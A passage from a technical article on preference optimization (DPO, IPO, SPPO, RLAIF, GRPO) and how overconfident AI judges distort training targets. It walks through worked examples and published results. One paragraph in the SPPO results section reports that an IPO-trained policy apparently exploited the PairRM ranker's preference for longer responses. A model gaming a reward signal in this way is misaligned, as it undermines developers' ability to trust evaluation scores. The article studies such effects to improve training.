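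IPO's targets for separate pairs also conflict more often than DPO's. If 70% prefer A to B and 70% prefer B to C, Bradley-Terry implies that 84% prefer A to C. DPO's target for A over C then equals the sum of its other two targets. IPO's targets at τ = 0.1 are 2.0, 2.0 and 3.4, though the third would have to be 4.0 to be consistent with the first two. The best compromise depends on each response's win rate against all the others.

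### Smoothing and geometric averaging

A developer who has only hard labels can still give DPO a finite target by lowering every label from 1 to 1 − ε. Eric Mitchell proposed this in 2023 as conservative DPO. With β = 0.1, the target gap for every pair is 22.0 if ε = 0.1 and 8.5 if ε = 0.3. The 8.5 gap is right for the running example but wrong for pairs with other shares.

Smoothing suits data where the label is always the more popular response. If the labels are random votes, their average already reflects the disagreement, and smoothing counts part of it twice. When the true share is 0.70, smoothing with ε = 0.1 lowers the average label to 0.66 and the target to 6.6.

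Furuta and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, use "conservative DPO" for the more general loss with a separate p for each pair, which is the soft-label loss derived above. They propose replacing it with

−log σ(β(2p − 1)h).

The name comes from the derivation, which replaces each response's probability with a geometric average of both responses' probabilities, weighted by p and 1 − p. This multiplies the gap by 2p − 1, which is 0 when the label p is 0.50, 0.40 when p is 0.70, and 0.90 when p is 0.95.

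At the start of training, geometric averaging pushes on the gap with strength β(p − ½), exactly as soft-label DPO does. For a 0.70 label, soft-label DPO stops widening the gap once the gap reaches 8.5, while geometric averaging keeps pushing at a slowly falling rate and has no finite target for any label above one half. The probability therefore acts as a weight on the pair. If a judge reports 0.95 instead of 0.70, the pair counts 2.25 times as much at the start, but where the gap should end up doesn't change.

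The two losses also treat evenly split pairs differently. Soft-label DPO pulls their gaps toward zero, and geometric averaging ignores them. The pull can be useful, though Furuta and colleagues consider it unnecessary. If the policy has started to favor longer answers, for example, evenly split pairs whose answers differ in length are evidence against that preference, and geometric averaging can't use this evidence.

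They compared the losses on the same pairs, using the small model PaLM 2-XS as the policy. They took soft labels from the token probabilities of the larger PaLM 2-L, averaged over both orders of the two responses, and rounded them to get hard labels. Labels on the standard datasets were mostly above 0.95, so they also built pairs that were harder to tell apart. The table shows how often PaLM 2-L preferred the trained policy's response to its own.

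| Test set | Hard-label DPO | Soft-label DPO | Geometric averaging |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit summaries | 16.9% | 17.2% | 19.3% |
| Helpful dialogue | 86.2% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| Harmless dialogue | 75.4% | 75.0% | 77.7% |
| Everyday plans | 83.2% | 76.0% | 85.5% |
| Everyday plans, trained without labels of 0.80 or more | 84.8% | 68.6% | 86.9% |

Soft-label DPO, the method whose targets match the probabilities, did worst on four of the five. But it predicted which response PaLM 2-L would prefer more accurately than the other two methods, averaged over several kinds of test pair. Hard-label DPO's accuracy at predicting these preferences fell from 94% on familiar pairs to 62% on pairs that included GPT-4's responses.

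Furuta and colleagues conclude that modeling preferences well and writing good responses are different goals. A policy that matches the preferences still depends partly on the reference policy, so its most likely response can be one that was already common under the reference policy rather than one that people like. That is true, but β controls how much the reference policy matters. At β = 0.1, the labels of 0.50 to 0.80 in the last row set DPO targets between 0 and 13.9, whereas hard labels set no limit. Soft-label DPO may simply have stayed too close to the reference policy. The published comparison of β values covers only 0.1 to 0.5 and only the other two methods, so it doesn't test whether a smaller β would have closed the gap.

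PaLM 2-L provided both the training labels and the verdicts in the table. A win counted in full even if the judge gave it a probability of 0.51, which favors policies that concentrate on the judge's preferred answer. The results are good evidence that geometric averaging works with this judge, but weaker evidence against using calibrated targets.

### Constitutional AI and the 40–60% clamp

Training on soft labels from a language model predates DPO. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath et al., 2022), from Anthropic, used them to train a reward model for harmlessness without human labels for harm. The researchers gave a language model a conversation, two possible responses and a written principle, such as choosing the less harmful response. They rescaled the model's probabilities for "(A)" and "(B)" to add up to 1 and used the result as the soft label. They combined 182,831 of these labels with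 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness.

Bai and colleagues got "much better results" with soft labels than with hard ones, and suspected that this was because the soft labels were fairly well calibrated. The labels' probabilities did match the researchers' own rankings of a set of comparisons reasonably well, but this doesn't show how well they would match the votes of a larger population.

They also asked the labeling model to reason in writing before it chose, which pushed the probabilities close to 0 or 1, as it does for other judges. Reward models trained on these labels made the policy's responses more extreme. To counter this, the researchers clamped the probabilities, raising any below a lower limit to that limit and reducing any above an upper limit to that limit. Limits of 20% and 80% helped slightly. Limits of 40% and 60% helped more, so they used those for their main results.

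In the running example, the clamp lowers the label from 0.95 to 0.60. The true share is 0.70, so the label goes from 25 percentage points too high to 10 points too low. A reward model trained on the clamped label would learn a score gap of 0.41, compared with 0.85 for the true share and 2.94 for the original label. In DPO at β = 0.1, the target gap would be 4.1 for the clamped label and 8.5 for the true share.

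The clamp also erases most of the differences between pairs. A near-unanimous preference and a 70–30 split both end up at 0.60 if the judge was almost certain about each. Nearly every label here is close to 0 or 1, so clamping to 40–60% is almost the same as label smoothing with ε = 0.4.

The clamp's benefit doesn't show that the clamped labels were well calibrated. Moving the limits from 20–80% to 40–60% cuts the target score gap for confident labels from 1.39 to 0.41, which affects the policy much like making the KL penalty 3.4 times as strong. The tighter limits also reduce the influence of the AI's harmlessness labels relative to the human helpfulness labels, which weren't clamped. Either change could have made the policy less extreme. The paper describes the improvements as qualitative and gives no scores for the different limits.

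Averaging over several lines of reasoning would address the cause of the extreme labels. In Bai and colleagues' tests, averaging the probabilities from five explanations improved the model's accuracy slightly, but they used the clamp for training. A later Anthropic paper, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023), also used rescaled probabilities as soft labels, to train reward models that penalize traits such as a stated desire for power.

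### RLAIF

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, used soft labels as the standard form of AI feedback in their experiments at Google. They gave PaLM 2-L each pair of responses in both orders, took each response's probability from the tokens "1" and "2", and averaged it over the two orders. They then trained a reward model on the resulting labels, such as 0.6 and 0.4, with log loss, and used its scores as the reward for training the policy.

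Human evaluators preferred the policy trained on AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time for summaries and 63% for helpful dialogue. The figures for a policy trained on human labels were 73% and 64%, and neither difference between the two policies was statistically significant. Evaluators rated 88% of responses harmless after training on AI labels, compared with 76% after training on human labels.

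These results show that training on a judge's labels can produce a competitive policy, but they are weak evidence about the value of soft labels, because the comparison changed both the source of the labels and their form. Lee and colleagues chose soft labels because they carry more information than hard ones. However, they measured label quality by rounding each label and counting how often it agreed with a human choice, so labels of 0.51 and 0.99 counted the same. Written reasoning improved agreement with people, but this measure can't show whether it also made the labels too extreme.

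The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes this kind of training as replacing the human preference probability with an AI's estimate of it. The survey lists overconfidence among the errors that can distort the objective.

### Soft, hard and recalibrated labels on the same pairs

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization* (MMPO), built soft labels from ratings. If A's rating is m points higher than B's, the label is σ(γm), where γ sets how quickly a difference in ratings becomes a strong preference. Used in DPO, this label sets a target gap of

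h = γm / β.

A policy that fits every pair therefore depends only on the ratio of γ to β, so doubling both leaves every target unchanged. The researchers chose γ by accuracy on validation data, which doesn't ensure that a label of 0.70 corresponds to a 70% share.

They trained the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model on two datasets. UltraFeedback has ratings from GPT-4, and SHP has net votes from Reddit users. The table shows scores on MT-bench, where GPT-4 graded the responses from 1 to 10.

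| Training labels | UltraFeedback | SHP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 6.84 | 6.84 |
| Hard | 7.40 | 6.49 |
| Hard, without close pairs (best cutoff) | 7.07 | 7.08 |
| Smoothed, ε = 0.1 or 0.2 | 7.12 | – |
| Soft, from rating differences | 7.53 | 7.23 |

On SHP, training on hard labels from Reddit votes made the model worse than before training, while soft labels from the same votes improved it. This result is more persuasive than the one on UltraFeedback, where the gain was only 0.13 and GPT-4 both supplied the ratings used for training and graded the trained models. Smoothing every label by the same amount did worse than leaving the labels hard, which suggests that the differences between pairs mattered. IPO scored only 6.50 on UltraFeedback, so a bounded target didn't help by itself.

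These results seem to contradict the poor performance of soft-label DPO in the PaLM experiments, since MMPO uses the same loss. One plausible explanation is that Kim and colleagues tuned the strength of their labels through γ, while Furuta and colleagues took theirs directly from the judge. The Gemma models also trained for up to three passes over the data. In the third pass, the hard-label model's gaps rose sharply as its MT-bench score fell, so there was more overfitting for soft labels to prevent.

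Training on the soft labels also made the policy's preference probabilities, σ(βh), better calibrated. Their ECE on the older human preference sets in RewardBench was 0.097, compared with 0.198 after training on hard labels. But nobody measured the calibration of the soft labels themselves. It was probably poor for SHP, because a lead of 100 net votes may mean a narrow preference on a popular post, while a lead of ten may mean near-unanimity on an obscure one.

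Newer methods also adjust DPO for each preference pair, with modest gains. *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (2025) raised a Llama model's average score on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard from 40.7 to 42.0, while β-DPO, a rival method, reached 42.9. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) uses soft labels to decide how much to regularize each pair. It treats labels of 0 or 1 as ground truth and does not regularize those pairs, so it is especially harmful for a judge to be certain and wrong.

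*PLC-DPO* (2026) estimates the probability that each label is correct, reversed or really a tie, and uses these estimates to control the loss. This separates two situations that can produce the same soft label. A label of 0.70 in favor of A might mean that 30% of people prefer B, so the policy should learn a moderate gap. It might also mean that everyone shares the same preference but the label has a 30% chance of being wrong about it, in which case the correct gap is large but its direction is uncertain.

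Kargi and Salinas come closest to testing calibration itself, although they rated chatbots rather than training a policy. Their calibrated soft labels gave better ratings than hard verdicts at every number of labeled comparisons they tried, and the advantage was largest with the least data. But a fixed soft label of 0.75 for every winner worked just as well.

Neither the PaLM nor the Gemma experiments varied calibration while keeping the judge's ranking of the pairs the same. Furuta and colleagues changed which pairs were in the data, and Kim and colleagues compared different kinds of label. A direct test would train four policies on the same pairs, each with a different type of label: the judge's raw probabilities, recalibrated probabilities, rounded verdicts, and uniformly smoothed verdicts.

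Each policy in such a test would need its own search over β. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) points out that rescaling a reward changes its margins but not its accuracy, so a test meant to compare labels can easily end up comparing their scales. If the judge's overconfidence is uniform, the policies trained on raw and temperature-scaled labels should perform about equally well once each has its best β. A map that also corrects for topic or length could still produce a better policy, and the size of that improvement would show how much the errors that β can't fix hurt performance.

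## Self-play training on estimated win rates

DPO and IPO fit a target for each pair, but a better fit doesn't always produce a better policy. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) gives an example in which one policy has a lower DPO loss than another (0.59 against 0.64) but also a slightly lower win rate against the starting model (0.69 against 0.70). Self-play methods train on win rates directly. The policy generates several responses to a prompt, a ranker or judge compares them, and training makes a response more likely if its average preference probability is above one half.

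Training on estimated win rates changes which calibration errors matter. In DPO, a judge that exaggerates all log odds by the same factor has the same effect on the targets as a smaller β. But a win rate is an average of probabilities, and the same exaggeration moves some of those probabilities much more than others.

### A policy that no rival beats

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes training as a game between two policies. Each policy writes a response to the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers its response. For policies π and π′, the payoff to π is

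P(π ≻ π′) = average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ from π′.

The two payoffs always add up to 1. The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time against every other policy. Both players using it is a Nash equilibrium, because neither can gain by switching.

Such a policy exists even if preferences are cyclic. Suppose 70% of people prefer A to B, 70% prefer B to C, and 70% prefer C to A. Each response loses to another, but a policy that writes each one a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival.

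### How SPPO sets its targets

The best-known method of this kind is Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO), which Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Each round has five steps:

1. The current policy, π_t, writes K = 5 responses to each of about 20,000 prompts.
2. The ranker PairRM gives each pair a score gap s, which SPPO converts to a probability, σ(s).
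3. SPPO estimates each response's win rate, P̂, by averaging its probabilities against all five responses, counting the comparison with itself as one half.
4. It keeps the responses with the highest and lowest average score gaps and discards the other three.
5. It trains the policy on these two responses with the loss (log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η(P̂ − ½))².

The new policy then becomes π_t for the next round. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds.

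Unlike DPO, which uses the difference between two responses' log-ratios, this loss sets a target for each response's log-ratio. A response with a win rate of one half should keep the same probability.

The constant η determines how far a win rate moves the policy. Wu and colleagues set it to 1,000. This large value is probably not a misprint, because their appendix uses it in a derivation and *S-SPPO* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a modified version of the method.

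With η at 1,000, a win-rate error of 0.1 moves the target by 100. For a 300-token response, that means making tokens about 40% more likely on average. For comparison, a label of 0.95 in DPO at β = 0.1 sets a target gap of 29.4.

In the running example, suppose 70% of people prefer response A to each of the other four, and the ranker outputs 0.95 each time. A's true win rate, including the comparison with itself, is 0.66, so its target should be 160. The ranker's estimate of 0.86 sets the target at 360 instead.

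The policy probably can't reach either target. A response's probability can't exceed 1, so its log-ratio can't exceed the negative log of its current probability. For a 300-token response with a geometric mean token probability of 0.7, that limit is 107.

The targets therefore act mainly as a push. At the start of a round, the strength of the push is proportional to P̂ − ½, and η scales every push equally, like a learning rate. The overconfident ranker pushes A up 2.25 times as hard as it should, the same ratio as at the start of DPO training. The policy also stops well short of fitting the targets fully, because Wu and colleagues kept the model from the first pass through each round's prompts.

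### Replacing the normalizing term with η/2

The target η(P̂ − ½) is a simplification. The exact update multiplies each response's probability by exp(η × win rate), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This gives

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η · P(y ≻ π_t) − log Z,

where Z is the average of exp(η × win rate) over the current policy's responses. Estimating Z takes extra samples, so SPPO replaces log Z with η/2.

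Wu and colleagues justify setting log Z to η/2 by assuming disordered preferences, in which a fair coin flip decides which response in each pair everyone prefers. With enough responses, each one then wins about half its comparisons, and log Z approaches η/2. They also work out the opposite case, a strict ranking in which the better response always wins. In that case, log Z is about 993 when η is 1,000, almost twice the 500 that SPPO uses.

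The lowest possible value of log Z is η/2, because a policy's average win rate against itself is always one half and the log of an average exponential is never below the average exponent. Log Z equals η/2 only if every response has a win rate of exactly one half, in which case there is nothing to learn.

The table shows the difference for a policy that can write only five responses, all equally likely, with a strict ranking among them.

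| Win rate | Exact target, η = 1,000 | SPPO's target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 1.6 | 400 |
| 0.7 | −198 | 200 |
| 0.5 | −398 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −598 | −200 |
| 0.1 | −798 | −400 |

The exact update puts nearly all the probability on the winner, which makes it five times as likely. That is a log-ratio of 1.6, whereas SPPO's target is 400, which is impossible to reach.

Wu and colleagues argue that the constant doesn't need to be exact, because subtracting the same baseline from every reward leaves the average policy gradient unchanged. That is true for a representative sample of the policy's responses, but SPPO trains only on the best and worst of five. With the exact log Z, training would lower the probability of the worst response and barely raise that of the best. With η/2, it lowers one and raises the other, which may well work better in practice. Other methods don't need to estimate log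 Z. REBEL, which appeared at about the same time, fits the difference between two responses' log-ratios to the difference in their win rates, so log Z cancels.

Overconfidence doesn't make this approximation too high or too low on average across the sample, because the win rates among the five responses average one half for any ranker whose two probabilities for a pair add up to 1, however extreme those probabilities are.

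The method's convergence guarantee doesn't cover these experiments, though. It requires exact updates and an η that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, and it applies to the average of the policies from all rounds rather than to the last one. At η = 1,000, the most that the inequality in the proof can guarantee is that this average policy wins at least 0.05% of comparisons against any rival.

### How keeping every winner can still reverse win rates

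Suppose response A narrowly beats opponents C, D and E, while response B easily beats C but narrowly loses to D and E. The table shows what happens when a judge multiplies every logit by 3.5, which turns a probability of 0.70 into 0.95.

| | Against C | Against D | Against E | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, true shares | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| B, true shares | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
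| A, judge's probabilities | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| B, judge's probabilities | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

The judge picks the right winner in all six comparisons, but it reverses the order of the win rates. The distortion raises the probabilities of narrow wins the most, since 0.55 rises by 12 percentage points while 0.95 can rise by only 5. As a judge's probabilities become more extreme, a response's estimated win rate approaches the fraction of opponents it beats, which is three out of three for A and one out of three for B.

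If A and B were evenly matched, SPPO's targets for these five responses would be 30 for A and 70 for B using the true shares, but 101 for A and 33 for B using the judge's probabilities. A version of SPPO that trained on all five responses would therefore push A up more than B, when it should push B up more.

The version Wu and colleagues ran is partly protected, perhaps by accident. It chooses the best and worst responses by average score gap, which is an average of logits. Multiplying every logit by 3.5 doesn't change the ranking, so SPPO would still select B as the winner. B's target would be too low, at 33 instead of 70, and A wouldn't be in the training data.

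This kind of reversal also requires preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each response a single score. Under that model, the response with the highest score has the best chance against every opponent. Zhang and Ranganath prove that it has the highest win rate against any mix of opponents, even if the judge distorts the probabilities, as long as the distortion is strictly increasing. The preferences in the table don't fit the model because A's results imply that C, D and E are equally good, while B's results imply that C is much worse.

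A real judge's estimated win rates can violate the Bradley-Terry model even when people's preferences follow it, for example if the judge is more overconfident about some pairs than others.

### When the solution survives

Reversed win rates don't necessarily change the solution of the game. Suppose A beats all four other responses, though only 51% of people prefer it to B. The solution is then to write A every time, because any rival that writes something else wins less than half the time. A judge that exaggerates the probabilities but keeps every winner the same produces the same solution.

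With the true shares, B still has a higher win rate than A against the initial mix of five responses, so an early update favors B. Most of B's advantage comes from beating C, so as the policy stops writing C, that advantage disappears and A takes over. A developer who trains for only three rounds may stop before A takes over, so a distortion can matter in practice even if it leaves the solution unchanged.

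The same protection extends to groups of responses. The Smith set is the smallest group in which every member beats every response outside it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (2025) studies which transformations of the preference probabilities keep the solution inside this set. The solution stays inside if the same response still wins each pair and the pair's two probabilities still add up to 1. If the solution sometimes produced a response from outside the set, a rival that produced only the solution's responses from inside the set would beat it more than half the time.

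Within the group, however, the sizes of the probabilities determine the mix. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 90% prefer C to A. In a three-way cycle like this, each response's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B gets the largest weight because the margin between A and C is the largest.

| | True shares | After multiplying logits by 3.5 |
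| --- | --- | --- |
| A beats B | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| B beats C | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| C beats A | 0.90 | 0.9995 |
| Weight on A | 17% | 27.5% |
| Weight on B | 67% | 45% |
| Weight on C | 17% | 27.5% |

The distortion makes the three contests look more alike, so the mix moves toward equal weights. Under the true shares, a rival that always writes C would beat the distorted mix 56.5% of the time, while no rival can beat the correct mix more than 50% of the time.

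A KL penalty weakens this protection even when one response beats all the others. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* includes a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference policy, and *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) notes that this gives the game a unique equilibrium. With only two responses and a penalty of strength τ, the gap between their log-ratios at equilibrium is

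(p − ½) / τ,

which is exactly the IPO target. A judge that reports 0.95 instead of 0.70 again makes the gap 2.25 times too large. It favors the right response but takes the policy too far from the reference.

### What an error in the probabilities can cost

If no estimated preference probability is off by more than ε, the policy that solves the estimated game has a true win rate of at least ½ − ε against any rival. Its estimated win rate is at least ½, and because a win rate is an average of preference probabilities, that estimate is also off by at most ε.

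If a judge is never off by more than 0.25, as in the running example, the best possible rival wins at most 75% of the time. This guarantee is weak, and the rival's actual win rate is often lower. In the cycle above, the largest error is about 0.21, which gives a limit of 71%, but the best rival wins only 56.5% of the time.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) proves a similar result for several agents that learn rewards from comparisons. Its error bound shrinks with the inverse square root of the number of comparisons, so four times as much data halves it. The bound covers errors from limited data but not from judge bias, since more labels from a biased judge make the estimates converge on that judge's preferences.

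Guarantees for Nash learning depend on similar assumptions. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out that the original analysis assumes the preference model is known. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) instead estimates the model from data, and its offline algorithm subtracts a penalty where the estimate is uncertain. The algorithm has a performance guarantee that holds with high probability, assuming that the true preferences belong to a known, finite set of candidates.

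*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (2026) most directly addresses a policy trained on proxy preferences but judged by human ones. One term in its bound shrinks as training continues, but others don't. One of these other terms disappears under an additional assumption that gives every policy under consideration the same value in the proxy game as in the human game. A developer can't establish this equality by training for longer.

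A developer can't substitute a judge's ECE for ε in any of these results, because ECE is an average over a test set, while ε has to cover every response a rival might write, including ones unlike anything in the test set.

### SPPO's results

Wu and colleagues tested SPPO on two small models that were current in 2024, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. They used AlpacaEval 2.0, in which GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's responses to 805 prompts with its own. The table shows Mistral's win rates, adjusted for response length. Before SPPO training, Mistral scored 17.1% and its responses averaged 1,676 characters.

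| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Characters after round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO | 23.8% | 24.2% | 22.3% | 2,189 |
| IPO | 23.8% | 21.1% | 20.1% | 2,760 |
| SPPO | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 2,163 |

An outside developer's DPO model, trained with the same ranker, reached 26.4%, so SPPO's lead over the best DPO result was about two points. SPPO raised Llama from 22.9% to 38.8%. The gains on other tests were mixed. Mistral's score on MT-Bench fell from 7.51 to 7.21 in the first round and ended at 7.59.

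The IPO results illustrate the effect of systematic error in a ranker. By PairRM's scores, every method improved in every round, and IPO's final model beat SPPO's. By GPT-4 Turbo's length-adjusted scores, IPO got worse after the first round. Wu and colleagues think that IPO exploited PairRM's preference for longer responses, which is plausible because IPO's responses were by far the longest. SPPO's responses also grew longer, though by less. Its higher scores don't show that PairRM's probabilities were accurate.

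### Five opponents or two

To test whether SPPO needs precise win rates, Wu and colleagues compared K = 5 with K = 2. In both cases, the policy wrote five responses and PairRM chose the best and worst. With K = 2, the estimated win rate used only those two responses, so the winner's was

P̂ = (½ + P(winner ≻ loser)) / 2.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 3, not adjusted for length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
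| K = 2 | 23.9% | 26.9% | 28.3% | 28.2% |
| K = 5 | 24.8% | 26.9% | 28.5% | 31.0% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that SPPO is robust to noise in the estimated win rates. The length-adjusted results support this, since the final difference is well within the sampling error for 805 prompts. K = 5 leads more clearly without the adjustment, but its responses were also longer.

The squared loss should make training robust to this noise, because it is lowest at the average of its targets. If a response's estimated win rate is 0.10 too high on one prompt because it happened to face weak opponents, and a similar response's is 0.10 too low on another, the errors cancel. If the choice of opponents shifts a typical estimate by 0.15, the error averaged over 20,000 independent prompts is about 0.001.

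If PairRM adds 0.10 to the estimated win rates of longer responses, that error still averages 0.10 over all 20,000 prompts. Sampling more opponents reduces the sampling error in PairRM's estimates but doesn't remove this bias. Both settings used the same ranker, so the comparison couldn't have detected its biases.

With K = 2, the winner's estimated win rate can't exceed 0.75, which limits its target to 250. With K = 5, the limits are 0.90 and 400. The length-adjusted results were similar despite this difference, which suggests that the choice of winner and loser may matter more than the exact targets. Neither setting used recalibrated probabilities, which would test this directly.

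### S-SPPO and near-identical responses

Chen and colleagues checked whether PairRM wrongly estimates win rates far from one half when two responses are similar. They measured the similarity between the winning and losing responses with a separate text-embedding model. PairRM's estimates were often far from one half even when the similarity was above 0.9. The pattern held when they used two other embedding models.

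Their method, S-SPPO, shrinks the win rates of similar responses:

P̂_c = ½ + (1 − S)(P̂ − ½),

where S is the similarity between the winner and the loser, from 0 to 1. If S is 0.8, an estimated win rate of 0.86 becomes 0.57, and its target falls from 360 to 72. S-SPPO also adds a penalty that keeps the policy's internal representations of the two responses apart.

The table shows length-adjusted AlpacaEval scores for Llama-3-8B after three rounds. SPPO's score is higher here than the 38.8% reported above because these scores come from a different automatic judge.

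| Method | Win rate |
| --- | --- |
| SPPO | 44.8% |
| With shrunken win rates | 46.2% |
| With the representation penalty | 45.2% |
| With both (S-SPPO) | 47.5% |

Shrinking the win rates added 1.4 points. Chen and colleagues also report that Llama's scores fell over the three rounds of plain SPPO, from 8.01 to 7.93 on MT-Bench and from 31.0 to 29.8 on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts. With S-SPPO, both scores rose. They call the Arena-Hard drop a "severe performance collapse", which is too strong for 1.2 points, especially as SPPO improved in every round on AlpacaEval.

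Chen and colleagues call the method calibration, but they didn't fit it to human votes or check the new probabilities against any. Similarity is only a rough guide to preference shares, because two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ by a single minus sign and nearly everyone would prefer the correct one. They acknowledge this, and argue that misjudging such a pair weakens the training signal without reversing it. Their models' scores on grade-school mathematics problems didn't fall.

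It is also unclear whether similarity itself helps. Responses to the same prompt usually resemble each other, so the formula shrinks most targets, much as a smaller η would. The ablation has no version that shrinks every win rate equally, by the formula's average amount.

Chen and colleagues prove that shrinking pair probabilities in this way keeps the game's payoffs adding up to 1, because the similarity is the same in both directions. The shrunken game therefore has an equilibrium that self-play can approach in theory. Shrinking doesn't change which response wins each pair, so a response that beats all others remains the solution, but a solution that mixes several responses can change. They also bound the effect of the representation penalty, but with the penalty weight of 1 that they used, the upper bound on a rival's win rate is 2.5, which is uninformative because win rates can't exceed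 1.

### Training on a deliberately sharpened judge

Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter judge to compare responses and averaged its probabilities over both orders of each pair. They then deliberately distorted the probabilities by multiplying the logits by 5 to simulate "more opinionated preferences". The scaling turns 0.55 into 0.73 and 0.70 into 0.99.

They then trained policies to raise their win rate against the starting model, which stayed fixed, rather than against a copy of the current policy. Some policies trained on the sharpened judge's probabilities, and others on a second pairwise judge or a reward model, both trained on the sharpened judge's labels. The table shows the final win rates according to the sharpened judge for different strengths of the KL penalty.

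| Dataset and source of probabilities | β = 0.001 | β = 0.01 | β = 0.1 | β = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's data, sharpened judge | 65.3% | 66.4% | 68.4% | 45.1% |
| Anthropic's data, second judge | 69.9% | 69.9% | 65.9% | 43.2% |
| Anthropic's data, reward model | 65.7% | 64.6% | 69.9% | 51.7% |
| OpenAssistant, sharpened judge | 52.1% | 66.7% | 66.2% | 52.3% |
| OpenAssistant, second judge | 56.7% | 54.2% | 64.9% | 53.6% |
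| OpenAssistant, reward model | 62.0% | 52.0% | 54.3% | 50.4% |

Direct access to the judge that decided the final score didn't reliably help. Zhang and Ranganath found that the training loss predicted the win rate much better than the source of the probabilities did across all their settings, and they conclude that optimization difficulties mattered more than the source. The results varied so erratically that calibration effects of a few points would be hard to detect.

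The experiment also can't show whether sharpening does harm, because the sharpened judge defined the correct preferences in both training and testing. Evaluating the same policies with the unsharpened probabilities would have tested that.

Their theory suggests that a uniformly distorted win rate may not be wrong at all. They prove that any evaluation that respects both people's preferences and how often a model writes each response must be an average of h(p), where p is the preference probability and h is some strictly increasing function. The ordinary win rate uses h(p) = p, but preference data don't require that choice.

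On this view, a judge that multiplies every logit by 3.5 still measures a legitimate win rate, but with a different h that gives more credit for narrow wins. Some developers might prefer response A, which narrowly beats all three opponents, to response B, which wins once by a large margin. But they should choose that deliberately rather than get it by accident from an overconfident judge. No choice of h can justify errors that depend on topic or length, because h gives the same value to every pair with the same preference share.

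## Judge probabilities as rewards in reinforcement learning

DPO and SPPO turn each preference probability into a target for the policy. Reinforcement learning keeps making high-reward responses more likely until the developer stops training, because it has no such target.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Li and colleagues also used to train their judges. It has four steps for each prompt:

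1. The policy writes a group of responses, for example eight.
2. The judge gives each response i a reward r_i.
3. GRPO converts each reward into an advantage, A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s, where r̄ is the group's average reward and s is its standard deviation.
4. Training raises the probability of responses with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative ones, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

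The reward can be a preference probability, such as the chance that people prefer the response over a fixed reference answer or over the other responses in the group, or it can be the probability that a single response is correct. The advantage is computed the same way in each case, and this calculation determines which of the judge's errors affect the policy.

### Errors that cancel within a group

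Subtracting a prompt's average reward removes any constant that the judge adds to every reward for that prompt. If a judge's probabilities are 0.10 too high for every response to a coding question and 0.10 too low for every response to a chat question, the advantages are still exactly right for both questions. The subtraction also removes the arbitrary zero point of a reward model's scores.

Dividing by the standard deviation removes any change of scale. A judge that outputs 0.2 + 0.5r instead of the correct reward r still gives every response the correct advantage, even if its calibration error is large.

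Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation of the rewards, so doubling every reward doubles every advantage. This has the same effect as doubling the learning rate and halving the KL penalty. A developer can therefore correct a uniform scale error by tuning both settings, much as they can by searching over β in DPO.

The scale also matters if the judge's score is only one part of the reward. *RankBuffer* (2026) describes a GRPO baseline that converts a score s from 0 to 10 into 2s/10 − 1 and adds a separate reward for correct formatting. The conversion would not change GRPO's advantages if the judge's score were the only reward, but with two rewards it determines how much quality counts relative to formatting.

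### Why overconfidence doesn't cancel

The overconfident judge in the running example multiplies every log odds by about 3.5. This doesn't multiply the probabilities by a constant, because they can't go above 1. The table shows a group of four responses, each rewarded with the probability that people prefer it to a fixed reference answer.

| Response | True share | Correct advantage | Judge's probability | Resulting advantage |
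| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.95 | 1.39 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| C | 0.60 | −0.23 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| D | 0.35 | −1.39 | 0.10 | −1.70 |

The judge ranks the four responses correctly, but training on its probabilities makes C more likely when it should become less likely. Its probabilities also remove almost all of A's lead over B, and most of the training signal goes toward making D less likely.

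If the developer used the judge's log odds as the reward instead, the factor of 3.5 would cancel completely. The same is true of training on a reward model's raw scores, so uniform overconfidence does less harm there than it does with an LLM judge's probabilities. But switching from probabilities to log odds also changes the goal of training. As with DPO and IPO, log odds give much more credit than probabilities do for making a near-certain win even more certain.

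If the reward is a probability, a constant error in log odds doesn't cancel either. Suppose a judge adds 1 to the log odds of every response. Two responses that should get 0.50 and 0.95 get 0.73 and 0.98 instead, so the difference between them shrinks from 0.45 to 0.25.

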